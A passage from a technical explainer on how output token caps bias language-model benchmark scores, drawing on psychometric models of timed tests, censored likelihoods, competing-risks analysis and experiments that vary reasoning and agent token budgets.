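*Latency-Response Theory Model* (2025) applies the design to language models, using reasoning length in place of time. It replaces the logistic curve for accuracy with a very similar curve based on the normal distribution. It also gives each question a parameter for how strongly response length depends on the language model's speed, so a fast model can save more tokens on some questions than on others.

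All these versions assume that once ability, speed and the item's parameters are known, the time spent on an item gives no further information about whether the answer is right. The models can still allow for hard questions taking longer, because difficulty and time intensity are both item parameters.

For example, suppose half the questions in the slower model's benchmark are easy, with a time intensity of $\ln 5{,}000$ and a 95% success rate. The other half are hard, with a time intensity of $\ln 12{,}800$ and a 65% success rate. The cap cuts off 10% of the easy responses and 53% of the hard ones. Accuracy is 58% over all items and 85% over finished responses only, but the model would score 80% with ample tokens. An analysis that estimates each item's difficulty recovers the 80%, because it predicts a 65% success rate for the missing hard answers and 95% for the missing easy ones. This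 estimate is correct only if the truncated attempts at a question would have succeeded as often as the finished attempts at the same question.

### Putting the time limit into the likelihood

*Using Response Times to Model Not-Reached Items due to Time Limits* (Pohl, Ulitzsch and von Davier, 2019) applies the hierarchical model to students who run out of time. PISA's regression uses the number of not-reached items to indicate slow work, but that number is zero for everyone who finishes, however much time they have left. Times on individual items distinguish these students by speed. In a simulation, the hierarchical model recovered the true parameters despite the missing answers, and its estimates for individual test takers differed from those of models based on the number of not-reached items.

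The ability it estimates is effective ability, not ability at the exam's target speed.

Guo, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling Not-Reached Items in Timed Tests*, object that this approach leaves out a piece of information. When time runs out during an item, the examiner doesn't know how long the item would have taken, but does know that it would have taken longer than the time left. Statisticians call this right-censoring. The likelihood, which is the probability that a model gives to the data actually observed, should include it. For a student who completes $S$ items and has $c$ minutes left for the next one, the likelihood is:

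$$L_i = \left[\prod_{j=1}^{S} P(X_{ij})\, f(T_{ij})\right] \times P(T_{i,S+1} > c)$$

Each completed item contributes the probability of the answer, $P(X_{ij})$, and the density of the time, $f(T_{ij})$. The last term is present only if the student runs out of time, and it comes from the item under way at that point. Later items contribute nothing. Because the student's true ability and speed are unknown, the fitting procedure averages this expression over their possible values, then searches for the item parameters that make the observed data most probable.

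Guo and colleagues simulated tests of 10 and 40 items with 1,000 to 10,000 examinees, and analysed each data set in three ways to measure how much error results from omitting the last term. In the most demanding conditions, half of the examinees ran out of time, and speed and ability had a correlation of 0.8. The table gives results for 10,000 examinees. For each test length, the first two rows show average errors for the last four items, and the third shows the typical error in a person's estimated ability, on a scale with a standard deviation of 1.

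| | Answers only | Answers and times | With the censoring term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 items: difficulty | −0.20 | −0.08 | about 0 |
| 10 items: time intensity | not estimated | −0.31 | about 0 |
| 10 items: ability | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| 40 items: difficulty | −0.10 | about 0 | about 0 |
| 40 items: time intensity | not estimated | −0.16 | about 0 |
| 40 items: ability | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

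Late items look too easy when the analysis ignores the times, because mostly fast students reach them, and in this simulation fast students are also able. Without the censoring term, the analysis underestimates the items' time demands by 27% on the short test and 15% on the long one. Omitting the term barely affects ability estimates, which is compatible with the results of Pohl and colleagues, so it matters mainly to an evaluator who wants to know about speed. When speed and ability were uncorrelated, all three analyses estimated ability equally well.

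The differences were even smaller in real data. Guo and colleagues took data from 2,335 students in 16 countries who had worked on 20 science items in PISA 2018, and imposed an artificial 30-minute limit. Only 44% of the students had finished within that time. Speed and ability were only weakly correlated (−0.17). Leaving out the censoring term lowered the estimated time demands of the late items by up to 4% and barely changed their estimated difficulties. The full model matched the distribution of total times better, especially near the limit. Guo and colleagues had first removed everyone who skipped items, quit early or guessed rapidly, so the result applies to cleaner data than an examiner would normally have.

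Under an output cap, each response has its own limit, and the likelihood becomes simpler:

$$L_{ij} = \begin{cases} P(X_{ij})\, f(T_{ij}) & \text{if the response finished} \\ P(T_{ij} > C) & \text{if the cap cut it off} \end{cases}$$

A student contributes at most one censoring term, however long the exam, while the slower model in the example contributes 28 for every 100 questions. Omitting these terms therefore causes less bias as an exam gets longer, but not as a benchmark gets larger. The second line contains no $X_{ij}$, so a truncated response affects the estimate of speed directly but the estimate of ability only through the correlation between speed and ability.

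### Running out of time and giving up

A model in which every unanswered question results from slowness underestimates the speed of students who quit early. Ulitzsch therefore adds a survival process, a statistical description of how long something lasts. At each position in the test, a student who is still working has some chance of stopping that depends on their endurance.

A language model comes closest to quitting when it gives up on a single question. *Disengage When Returns Diminish* (Much, Mutak and colleagues, 2026) reviews three ways to model this in people. Mixture models classify each response as either engaged or disengaged. Race models assume that test takers give up if the solution takes longer than the time they are willing to allow, and that this limit does not depend on their progress. Diffusion models, the most popular of the single-process models, assume that evidence builds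 up at a constant average rate. Much and colleagues doubt that this suits hard problems, on which people eventually run out of ideas.

In their own model, a test taker's information about an item grows quickly at first and then levels off:

$$I(t) = \mu\,(1 - e^{-\alpha t})$$

The ceiling $\mu$ is the most the person could work out about the item, and $\alpha$ is how quickly they approach it. They answer correctly when $I(t)$ reaches a threshold $c_1$, which is the same for everyone. They give up when their rate of progress falls below a second threshold $c_2$, which is lower for more persistent people. In one illustration, with $\mu = 10.4$ and $c_1 = 10$, the person would have found the answer at time 8.1 but gives up before time 6. With $\mu = 9$, they could not reach $c_1$ even with unlimited time.

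An output cap would add a third way for a response to end. Under the model, two responses truncated at the same length can have different chances of success, because one may be slowly approaching the threshold while the other has a ceiling below it and would eventually fail. A looping response is like a test taker with $c_2$ at zero, who never gives up however little progress they make. Much and colleagues report a good fit in two sets of exam data, but they fit each item separately and don't allow for correct guesses. An evaluator can't yet use the model to score a benchmark.

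### Correct and incorrect endings as rival events

A response that finishes is either right or wrong, and right and wrong responses can finish at different times. Medical statisticians use a method called competing risks for a similar problem, in which patients may die of one of several causes. A death from one cause rules out the others, and some patients are still alive when the study ends.

Jiang, Fang and Yu (2026), in *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished*, apply it to language models, with tokens as the time scale. Correct completion and incorrect completion are the rival events, and a response that reaches the cap is censored. The model has two hazards. $h_{\text{right}}(t)$ is the rate at which responses that are still running at token $t$ end with a correct answer, and $h_{\text{wrong}}(t)$ is the rate at which they end with an incorrect one. Together they determine the chance that a response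 is still running at $t$:

$$S(t) = \exp\left(-\int_0^t \left[h_{\text{right}}(u) + h_{\text{wrong}}(u)\right] du\right)$$

Each response then makes one of three contributions to the likelihood:

| Outcome | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Correct answer at token $t$ | $h_{\text{right}}(t)\,S(t)$ |
| Incorrect answer at token $t$ | $h_{\text{wrong}}(t)\,S(t)$ |
| Still running at the cap $C$ | $S(C)$ |

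The probability of a correct answer within a budget $B$ adds up the chances of finishing correctly at each earlier point:

$$P_{\text{right}}(B) = \int_0^B h_{\text{right}}(t)\,S(t)\,dt$$

This is all-items accuracy under a cap of $B$, for any $B$ up to the cap in the data. Suppose the hazards are constant, at 0.10 per thousand tokens for correct answers and 0.025 for incorrect ones. By 8,000 tokens, 50.6% of responses have ended correctly, 12.6% have ended incorrectly and 36.8% are still running. By 16,000 tokens, the figures are 69.2%, 17.3% and 13.5%. Finished-only accuracy is 80% at both points because the ratio of the hazards is constant. If incorrect answers tended to come later, finished-only accuracy would fall as the cap increased, even though the number of correct answers kept rising.

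Unlike the hierarchical model, this one does not assume that length is unrelated to correctness for a given question. It is useful for predicting results on new questions or combining runs that had different caps, but an evaluator doesn't need it to rescore stored responses under a smaller cap.

### What the competing-risks model found

Jiang and colleagues ran ten configurations of open-weight models on 2,787 problems from the MATH benchmark, with ten attempts at each. A cap of 4,096 tokens stopped 3.42% of the 278,700 responses. Thinking mode was off, so most responses were far shorter than a reasoning model's. The team fitted the hazards to 1,400 of the problems and tested the predictions on the other 1,387. The hazards depend on a numerical summary of each problem's text, and each configuration's hazards can rise and fall over the token range.

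In every configuration, the hazard of a correct answer rose early and then declined. In five of the ten, the hazard of an incorrect answer eventually overtook it, which agrees with ARC Prize's observation that slow answers are more often wrong. Configurations also failed in different ways. On the test problems, each made 13,870 attempts:

| Configuration | Correct | Incorrect | Hit the cap | All-items accuracy | Finished-only accuracy |
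|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | 10,806 | 3,041 | 23 | 77.9% | 78.0% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 12,235 | 285 | 1,350 | 88.2% | 97.7% |
| Gemma4 31B | 13,496 | 330 | 44 | 97.3% | 97.6% |

Qwen3.5 9B has slightly higher finished-only accuracy than Gemma4 31B, but its all-items accuracy is nine points lower. Nearly all of its failures are unfinished responses, so a larger cap could change its score a lot. Qwen2.5 14B almost always finishes and is wrong about a fifth of the time, so a larger cap could hardly change its score.

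The predicted curves follow the observed ones closely when averaged over all problems, but less closely within difficulty levels. Correct answers came earlier than predicted on the easiest problems and later on the hardest. At the full cap, the model predicted about the right share of correct answers but too many unfinished responses and too few incorrect ones. Evaluators need to separate unfinished from incorrect responses to know how the cap affected a score.

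The predictions for individual problems are weaker still. Jiang and colleagues used them to estimate how often at least one of ten attempts would succeed within 512 tokens. The direct calculation gave 90%, but the observed figure was 51%. Many problems with a predicted success rate of 20% are ones that a configuration solves nearly always or nearly never within 512 tokens, so further attempts at them add little. The direct calculation assumes that each new attempt has a 20% chance. Jiang and colleagues then fitted a correction for this variation to the training problems, which brought the estimate to 52%.

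Jiang and colleagues also used the model to choose a configuration and a cap for each new problem before generating anything. Sending every problem to Gemma4 31B at the full cap gave 97.30% correct completions. Their method gave 96.42% and cut mean cost by 53.39%. A simpler method, which looked up how the configurations had done on the 20 most similar training problems, gave 96.41% and cut mean cost by 43.95%, so most of the saving doesn't depend on modelling competing risks.

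The saving depends on hypothetical prices, which rose with the number of parameters a model uses for each token. Gemma4 31B cost 62 units per token and the cheapest configurations about 5. When Jiang and colleagues removed the price differences, the saving shrank to between 6% and 12%, and accuracy fell by more than the one point they had allowed. The method also kept the full cap for most problems, so it saved money mainly by choosing cheaper models. The result supports predicting success from a problem's text but provides little evidence about whether the model handles truncation correctly.

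### Response lengths when the model knows its budget

Routing research has also used the lognormal model with censoring. In *Rethinking Quality in Large Language Model Routing*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) collected about 6 million responses from 12 open-weight models. They gave each query to every model with 11 stated budgets, from 10 to 4,000 tokens, and once without one. A finished response gives the exact number of tokens the model needed, and a truncated one gives a lower bound.

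A model told its budget writes shorter answers, so the budget affects both where the response stops and how long it would have been without the cutoff. A response cut off when the model was told to use 500 tokens therefore doesn't show how long the answer would be if the model were told to use 1,000. Zhang and colleagues give each combination of model and stated budget its own shift and spread in length. Their predicted completion rates followed the observed ones as the budget grew.

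The same lognormal curve gives the expected number of tokens per response. With $\mu$ now standing for the mean log length and $\zeta$ (zeta) for $(\ln C - \mu)/\sigma$, it is:

$$E[\min(T, C)] = e^{\mu + \sigma^2/2}\,\Phi(\zeta - \sigma) + C\,\left[1 - \Phi(\zeta)\right]$$

The first term covers finished responses and the second covers truncated ones, each of which uses the whole cap. In the two-model example, the faster model would use about 7,100 tokens per question and the slower one about 10,800. The slower model would use 54% more tokens per question and score 16 points lower.

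Zhang and colleagues predict quality separately for finished and truncated responses, then weight the two predictions by the chance of finishing, as in the formula from Nie and colleagues. The separation helps because truncation affects tasks differently. A truncated answer to an ordinary question is rarely useful, but a truncated response to a harmful request is often still safe. Their full method recovered 60.9% of the gap between choosing at random and always making the best choice, compared with 55.0% without the separation.

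### When length depends on correctness

The hierarchical model can account for hard questions running long, but not for wrong attempts running longer than right attempts at the same question. Jiang and colleagues, for example, asked Qwen3-8B several times for the smallest odd prime factor of $2019^8 + 1$, which is 97. One attempt found it after 1,478 tokens. Another rejected 97 because of an arithmetic slip, went on to larger primes and gave a wrong answer after 3,032 tokens. A third was still testing 43 when it reached the cap. Qwen3-8B made all three attempts at the same question, so no estimate of ability, speed or difficulty can explain why the wrong attempt was longer.

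Guo and colleagues show how to extend the likelihood to such cases. If the length distribution differs between right and wrong answers, the censoring term becomes a weighted average:

$$P(T > C) = P(T > C \mid \text{right})\,P(\text{right}) + P(T > C \mid \text{wrong})\,P(\text{wrong})$$

Suppose a reasoning model would get 80% of questions right with ample tokens, and the cap cuts off 20% of the attempts that would have been right and 60% of those that would have been wrong. The truncation rate is then 28%, and finished-only accuracy is 89%. A statistical model that assumes correctness is independent of truncation would predict 89% accuracy for the truncated responses too, when the true figure is 57%, and so would overestimate the full score by nine points. The extended term plays the same role as the link between blanks and wrong answers in the Mislevy–Wu model, except that the evidence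 comes from length.

The direction of the dependence between accuracy and length also varies, so evaluators can't infer it from exam data. In the PISA data that Guo and colleagues analysed, correct answers took longer on average than incorrect ones on 13 of the 20 items, and about 50% longer on one late item. These raw averages mix differences between students with differences between answers, but they don't support assuming that a long response is probably wrong. For language models, most of the evidence suggests that longer responses are more often wrong.

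### What the data cannot show above the cap

None of these likelihoods contains information about what happens after the cap. In the last example, an evaluator would see 64 correct answers, 8 wrong ones and 28 truncated responses for every 100 questions. Those counts are compatible with any full score from 64% to 92%, and the lengths of the finished responses do not narrow that range. A model can produce a single figure only if we assume that the curve fitted below the cap continues above it.

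The lognormal model predicts that doubling the cap to 32,768 tokens would lower the slower model's truncation rate from 28% to 6%. But if a tenth of responses were stuck in loops, the rate could never fall below 10%. Survival analysts have models in which some cases never end, but the share of such cases is hard to estimate unless observation continues until almost all the others have ended. Jiang and colleagues avoid the problem by making no predictions beyond 4,096 tokens.

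An evaluator can at least check how well a model extrapolates below the real cap by pretending that the cap was half its size, fitting the model to what remains, and comparing its predictions with the responses that ended between the two caps. Guo and colleagues could have run this check, since some students went on answering after their artificial 30-minute limit, but they compared the model only with the times observed before the limit. A model that passes could still fail above the real cap, where loops make up a larger share of the remaining responses.

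### Too few models to describe a population

The upper level of the hierarchical model treats test takers as a sample from a population and estimates the correlation between ability and speed in that population. With 1,000 simulated examinees and 40 items, Guo and colleagues' estimates of this correlation were typically off by about 0.03. But a benchmark may compare only a dozen models. Even if the evaluator knew each model's ability and speed exactly, an observed correlation of 0.3 among 12 models would be compatible with a true value anywhere from −0.33 to 0.75, so the evaluator would not know whether slowness should raise or lower a model's estimated ability.

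Twelve models are also not independent draws, because models from the same family share training methods and data. Seven of Jiang and colleagues' ten configurations belong to the Qwen family and three to Gemma. Adding questions does not solve this, because it makes the estimates of each model's ability and speed more precise without adding any models.

With few models, it is safer to estimate each one's speed and accuracy separately, without modelling the population they come from. Repeated attempts at each question make this practical. Jiang and colleagues had 27,870 responses from each configuration, enough to fit separate hazard curves for each. Ten attempts at a question also show directly whether longer attempts are more often wrong, provided the attempts finish before the cap.

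## Varying the cap to find what more tokens would change

An evaluator who can rerun the language model with a higher token cap doesn't have to assume how truncated responses would have ended. In the earlier case, where 28 of every 100 responses were truncated, the rerun shows how many of those 28 questions the model gets right, at least among those it now finishes.

Evaluators vary the token limit in four ways, and each measures something different:

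| Design | What it measures | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Run every question under several caps | The score at each cap | One full run per cap, or a single run at the highest cap if the evaluator can cut the stored text |
| Rerun only the truncated questions | Roughly how many of them a higher cap would recover | Long responses, but only to some of the questions |
| Cut one long reasoning trace at several points and force an answer | What the model would answer if interrupted | One long run, plus a short call for each cut |
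| Tell the model its budget | How well the model adapts to a limit | One full run per budget |

### Extra-time experiments with students

Completion rates don't reveal time pressure when candidates guess, so Brent Bridgeman, in a chapter of Margolis and Feinberg's book, recommends randomly giving some candidates more time per question than others. The difference between the groups' average scores is the effect of the extra time.

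In 2000, Bridgeman and two colleagues ran such an experiment inside the SAT, an American college admissions test. They used a 30-minute section that did not count toward the score but looked like the sections that did, so candidates had no reason to try less hard. The researchers couldn't change the 30 minutes. Instead they removed questions, which gave some candidates up to 50% more time for each one, and compared scores on the questions that all versions shared. More than 8,000 candidates took each version, and a second experiment a year later used new questions. The chapter sets the results beside those of other exams:

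| Test | Extra time per question | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| SAT verbal | Up to 50% | Under 7 points on a scale of 200 to 800 |
| SAT maths, mostly comparing two quantities | Up to 50% | Under 7 points |
| SAT maths, standard multiple choice | Up to 50% | About 30 points for fairly able candidates, 20 in the repeat; near zero or negative for the weakest |
| Graduate Record Examinations, verbal and quantitative | 50% | 7 points on the same scale |
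| Law school admission test, reading | About 30% | 22 points at regular centres, 33 at fee-free ones (standard deviation about 100) |
| Stanford school tests | No limit instead of the suggested one | Under one raw mark, in either direction |

With more time, the weakest SAT candidates could lose marks, because they attempted hard questions they would otherwise have left blank and the test at that time penalised wrong answers. But on a medical licensing exam, extra time helped low scorers most. Bridgeman concludes that no single figure for the effect of extra time applies generally, so an evaluator can't correct one benchmark's scores with an effect measured on another.

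Extra time also changed answers well before the end of the test. On one SAT maths version, the share of correct answers to the twelfth of 17 shared questions rose from 51% to 61%. When a model doesn't know its cap, the evaluator can trace every gained mark to a truncated response.

Goldhammer proposed experiments for a different reason. *Can Response Speed Be Fixed Experimentally* (2015) summarises the idea that examiners don't need to model each person's speed statistically if they impose conditions that make everyone work equally fast. Goldhammer later gave German students from PISA 2012 the same kinds of reading task with and without a time limit on each item, and their timed ability was only moderately related to their untimed ability. The 2015 paper, a reply to Goldhammer, questioned whether an experiment can fix speed. An output cap doesn't, because it sets only a maximum number of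 tokens.

### Running every question under several caps

The most direct design is to repeat the whole benchmark at several caps, say 8,000, 16,000, 32,000 and 64,000 tokens. *An Empirical Study of LLM Reasoning Ability Under Strict Output Length Constraint* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested 30 models on common reasoning benchmarks under a wide range of length limits. The best model size and prompt style changed with the limit, so a result at one cap may not hold at another. The study also converted token limits into response times on a user's device, since users notice how long they wait rather than how many tokens the model produces.

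Scores from separate runs at different caps differ partly by chance. If a model has a 60% chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly, its scores on two runs under the same cap will typically differ by about 7 points. Unless the model knows its budget, an evaluator can avoid most of this noise by running it once with a 64,000-token cap and cutting the stored responses at 16,000 and 32,000 tokens. The scores at those two lengths then differ only because of responses that ended between them.

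If the evaluator runs each cap separately, one cap needs a repeat run to show how much results vary when the cap stays the same. Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, did this when studying which maths problems are hard for a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. They collected 128 responses to each of 1,023 problems and called a problem hard if at most 10% of the responses were right. Raising the cap from 1,024 to 5,120 tokens cut the truncation rate from 9.6% to 3.2%. Of the problems that were hard under either cap, 90% were hard under both. When they repeated the run without changing the cap, the overlap was 88%.

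The higher cap therefore changed the set of hard problems no more than a plain repeat did. Without the repeat, a reader might have attributed every change in the set to the cap. But this measure is coarse, because a problem whose success rate rises from 0% to 9% still counts as hard. The model was also small and wrote short solutions, so the result is weak evidence about reasoning models. Chakma and colleagues add that they changed the cap only during evaluation, and that a higher cap during training might have had other effects.

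### Rerunning only the truncated questions

If a cap cut off 28% of responses, rerunning just those questions at a higher cap saves nearly three quarters of the calls. But this can introduce a bias, because the model starts each question afresh and the new attempt may be short.

Suppose that half of a model's attempts at a question finish under the cap and are always right. The other half run longer and would be right 40% of the time with more tokens. The model's true success rate under the higher cap is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4, or 70%. If an evaluator keeps the finished attempts and reruns the truncated ones from scratch under the higher cap, the reruns will succeed 70% of the time, not 40%, because half of them finish under the original cap. The merged score is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.7, or 85%, which is too high because only the truncated attempts were replaced with new ones.

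The evaluator can remove the bias by feeding the unfinished text back to the model and letting it continue, but this requires the full reasoning trace. *LLM Complexity* (Wu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) used only open-weight models because most commercial services return only part of the reasoning or a summary. For a commercial model, the safer choice is to rerun every question at the higher cap. If the budget covers only a partial rerun, the merged score is probably too high whenever the model's longer attempts at a question are more often wrong than its shorter ones.

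### Cutting one trace and forcing an answer

An evaluator can close the reasoning early and make the model answer at once, rather than score an interrupted response as wrong. Wu and colleagues had each model write one trace of up to 16,000 tokens on problems such as sorting a list, cut it at budgets from 1,000 tokens upward, and asked for an answer at each cut. Every point on the curve comes from the same trace, so random variation between runs can't explain the differences. The curves were hard to predict from the mathematics of the problem. For one model, sorting lists of 80 numbers took more tokens to reach 50% accuracy than some problems that are much harder for a computer.

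In *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, Ballon, Verbeken and colleagues (2026) cut the reasoning traces of five open-weight models at every tenth of their length. On one of their question sets, GPQA Diamond, which has 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each, accuracy rose from between 31% and 42% with no reasoning to between 49% and 73% with the whole trace. Random tokens of the same length left accuracy near its no-reasoning level, so the gain came from the content of the reasoning. Despite the overall gain, on 7% to 11% of the questions the model was right without reasoning and wrong after it.

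Forcing a model to answer when it reaches an output cap can give a much higher score than counting only the answers it finished in time. In *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?*, Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026) stopped Qwen3-14B after 512 tokens of reasoning on 500 questions from MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test with ten options per question. By then, only 18.2% of the runs had finished with a correct answer. When they forced an answer from the unfinished runs, accuracy was 59.7%. Most of that score did not come from the 512 tokens, because the model could answer about 50% of the questions correctly with no reasoning.

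The score also depends on which model gives the answer. In *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget*, Wang, Xue and colleagues (2026) cut the traces of seven reasoning models on five multiple-choice benchmarks. They compared forced answers with those of Jev, a separate model that chooses among options without writing any reasoning. They gave Jev the question and about the last 1,000 tokens before the cut. They kept the original answer when a response had finished within the budget.

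| Reasoning budget | Reasoning model forced to answer | Jev answers | Cost with forced answers, as a share of the full run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53.4% | 68.0% | 4.7% |
| 500 | 65.5% | 73.9% | 22.2% |
| 1,500 | 71.7% | 75.8% | 38.3% |
| 4,000 | 75.0% | 76.5% | 57.7% |
| 16,000 | 76.8% | 77.0% | 88.3% |

The full run scored 76.9%. With forced answers, a 4,000-token cap scored within two points of that at 58% of the cost. Jev's lead at small budgets comes partly from its own knowledge, since it scored 68.0% without any reasoning. An evaluator should therefore use the reasoning model's own answers to measure that model, though the combination with Jev is a fair configuration to test when estimating what a company could get for a given price.

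### An experiment where half the reasoning did worse than none

In these forced-answer experiments, some reasoning beat none on average. Su, Purushothaman and colleagues (2026) reported the opposite in *Broken Chains*. They measured how many tokens a model normally used on AIME contest problems, then capped output at 10%, 30%, 50% and 70% of that number. DeepSeek-V3.2 solved 53% of the problems when told to answer without explicit reasoning, and 17% when allowed to reason but stopped at half its usual length. At 30% of the usual length, the figures were 47% and 7%. Gemini 3 Flash scored 67% without reasoning and 17% with a tenth of its normal reasoning. Grok 4.1, however, still scored 83% with a tenth.

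Su and colleagues conclude that incomplete reasoning misleads the models, because a model that is cut off makes up an ending from half-built arguments. But they don't describe any step that makes a model answer after the cut. If there was none, most of the stopped responses would contain no answer and would score zero, however good the reasoning was. DeepSeek's 17% would then mainly reflect truncation, and Grok's 83% might mean only that Grok finishes many problems well before its average length.

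The two conditions also had different limits, each set as a percentage of the tokens normally used in that condition. The runs without reasoning had a much smaller limit because their output is normally much shorter. The reported percentages all correspond to whole numbers out of 30, which suggests that 53% and 17% stand for 16 and 5 problems. The gap is too large to attribute to chance, but the experiment doesn't show whether the model was misled or interrupted. Forcing an answer at every cutoff, and reporting how many responses had finished by then, would distinguish the two.

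### Telling the model its budget

A model that is told its limit may adjust its responses to fit. *From Long to Short* (2025) gave LLaMA-3.1-8B different limits on the number of steps it could take to solve competition problems. Its responses became shorter as the limit tightened. Under the tightest limits, most of the shortest responses were wrong, so meeting the limit seemed to reduce accuracy.

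Carlon and colleagues found that asking Qwen3-14B to reason concisely within a stated token limit shortened its typical reasoning by 12% to 17%, but the size of the limit made little difference. As they raised the limit from 512 to 16,384 tokens, the median length on GPQA Diamond rose only from 3,741 to 3,925 tokens. At the 512-token limit, only 1.9% of responses stayed within it. If an evaluator stated that limit and plotted the resulting score at 512 tokens, the score would come almost entirely from longer responses.

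Carlon and colleagues tested whether the announcement helped by stopping the informed and uninformed runs at the same point and forcing answers from those that had not finished. On GPQA Diamond, the informed runs scored between 0.5 points lower and 1.3 points higher than the uninformed ones, depending on the stopping point. On MMLU-Pro, they scored 2.0 points higher at 512 tokens but showed no clear gain at larger budgets.

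A prompt that asked for concise reasoning and an early usable answer, without giving a number of tokens, worked better. It raised accuracy on MMLU-Pro at 512 tokens from 59.7% to 63.5%, though by 2,048 tokens the gain had shrunk to an uncertain one point. A run with an announced budget therefore tests the model and the wording together. That is the right test for a product that will use the same wording, but a low score doesn't show that the model couldn't have done better under the same limit with different wording.

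### Better reasoning or an earlier finish

An instruction or effort setting can raise the score at a given token limit by making the reasoning more useful per token, or by making the model stop sooner so that more answers finish within the limit. Carlon and colleagues separated these two effects for gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI open-weight models with low, medium and high effort settings.

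They first let the model finish at low or medium effort, then cut off a high-effort run on the same question at the same length and had the model answer from each trace. The lower settings scored 14.5 to 26.3 points higher in all eight comparisons. The lower-effort run had reached its conclusion by that point, while the high-effort run was usually still working, so the gap doesn't show that the model reasons better at lower effort.

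For a fairer test, they stopped all runs at 512 tokens and sorted the pairs into four groups, according to which of the two runs had finished. The overall difference in accuracy is then a weighted sum:

$$\Delta = \sum_{g} w_g\, d_g$$

Here $w_g$ is the share of pairs in group $g$ and $d_g$ is the difference in accuracy within it. Pairs in which only the lower-effort run had finished contributed 3.4 to 15.8 points, more than any other group in every comparison. Pairs in which both runs were still working contributed between −1.0 and 3.2 points, and none of the differences there was statistically clear. So at 512 tokens, low effort was ahead mainly because it had finished when high effort had not. High effort could still be more accurate when Carlon and colleagues let it run to the end.

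Qwen's early-answer instruction did both. When every run received the same prompt for its final answer, the instruction added 3.1 points at 512 tokens, and about 1.7 of those points came from pairs in which neither run had finished. Those pairs are mostly from harder questions, because runs on easy ones end sooner, so the result applies to unfinished work on hard questions and not to the benchmark as a whole.

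### Token budgets for agents

An agent is a model that repeatedly takes an action, such as running a command, then reads the result and decides what to do next. Evaluators often limit the total tokens in an attempt, counting what the model reads as well as what it writes. These budgets run to millions of tokens, and a small one can stop an agent mid-task.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, worked with the security company Irregular to measure how raising the token cap affected success on hacking tasks. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from March 2026, models had up to 50 million tokens per attempt. They solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points, and models released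 in November 2025 gained more than older ones.

AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports the effect as a time horizon, which is how long a task would take a skilled person if a model succeeds at it 80% of the time. For the strongest models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimated horizon on cyber tasks from about 2 hours to about 14. It also made the trend over the past year's models about 60% steeper, because newer models used the extra tokens better. The longest task in AISI's suite takes a person 12 hours, so the 14-hour figure is an extrapolation, and the size of the increase is less certain than its direction.

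Small token budgets limit agents most on long tasks. In data from AISI and METR, a group that measures how long a task AI systems can complete, the number of tokens an agent needed rose almost in proportion to the time a person would take, from thousands for a minute of work to millions for an hour. One simulated attack would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

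The effect varies. In another AISI study, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models far larger budgets than usual on five benchmarks, with five attempts at each task in each of two conditions. The model was told whether each answer it submitted was right in only one of the conditions. In both, it could submit again, and an attempt counted as a success if any submission was right. An attempt ended early if the model kept submitting the same answer.

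| Benchmark | Usual budget | New budget | Average gain in points | Attempts without feedback that used up the new budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 1.9% |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 5.8% |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 34.5% |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 7.9% |
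| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.0% |

The gain from a higher cap depends on the starting budget. On the two software benchmarks, the usual budgets were already large, and AISI reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance by about 25%. The scoring also favours large budgets because any correct submission counts, so the score can never fall as the budget grows, and some of the extra tokens go to extra guesses. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points when the model received feedback on whether its answers were correct, and 8.3 points when it did not.

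McFadyen and colleagues varied the budget for the whole attempt, not the output cap on each response. Every call to a model had the same limit of 16,000 reasoning tokens. Their results therefore show what more steps and more submissions add, but not whether a longer response to one question would help.

### Claims that a model cannot do something

Developers and governments use dangerous-capability tests to decide whether a model needs stronger safeguards. AISI gives the example of a model that solves 5% of tasks with a budget of 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million, which could put it past a threshold for concern. If each doubling of the budget adds the same amount, the score rises by about 5.4 percentage points per doubling and would reach about 35% at 100 million tokens.

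Attackers could afford such budgets. At 50 million tokens, AISI's attempts cost around $10 on average and always less than $60, so a hundred attempts would cost about $1,000. Attackers can also often check their own work, because an intrusion either succeeds or fails. Telling the model whether each submission was right is therefore realistic for cyber tasks, but less so for open-ended questions where the attacker has no way to check.

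Failure under a small budget shows only that the model did not succeed with these tools and this many tokens. If a safety case needs a stronger claim, evaluators should set the budget by what a plausible attacker could spend and publish the success rate at several smaller budgets. Irregular suggests also reporting the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeeded. This cost falls as a larger budget produces the first successes, then rises once most of the extra tokens go to attempts that will fail anyway. The budget where it is lowest is sensible for a user who wants value for money, but it is not an upper limit, since an attacker may pay more for a success.

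### When a flat curve measures ability

An evaluator can't keep doubling the budget for ever, and needs a rule for when to stop. McFadyen and colleagues measure how steeply the score is still rising at the largest budget $C$:

$$g = \frac{y(C) - y(C/2)}{\log_{10} 2}$$

Here $y$ is the score in percentage points, and $g$ is the gain per tenfold increase in tokens. They call growth weak if $g$ is below 1, so the last doubling of tokens added less than 0.3 points. By this measure, all ten models in their data on short hacking tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens, so those scores are lower bounds.

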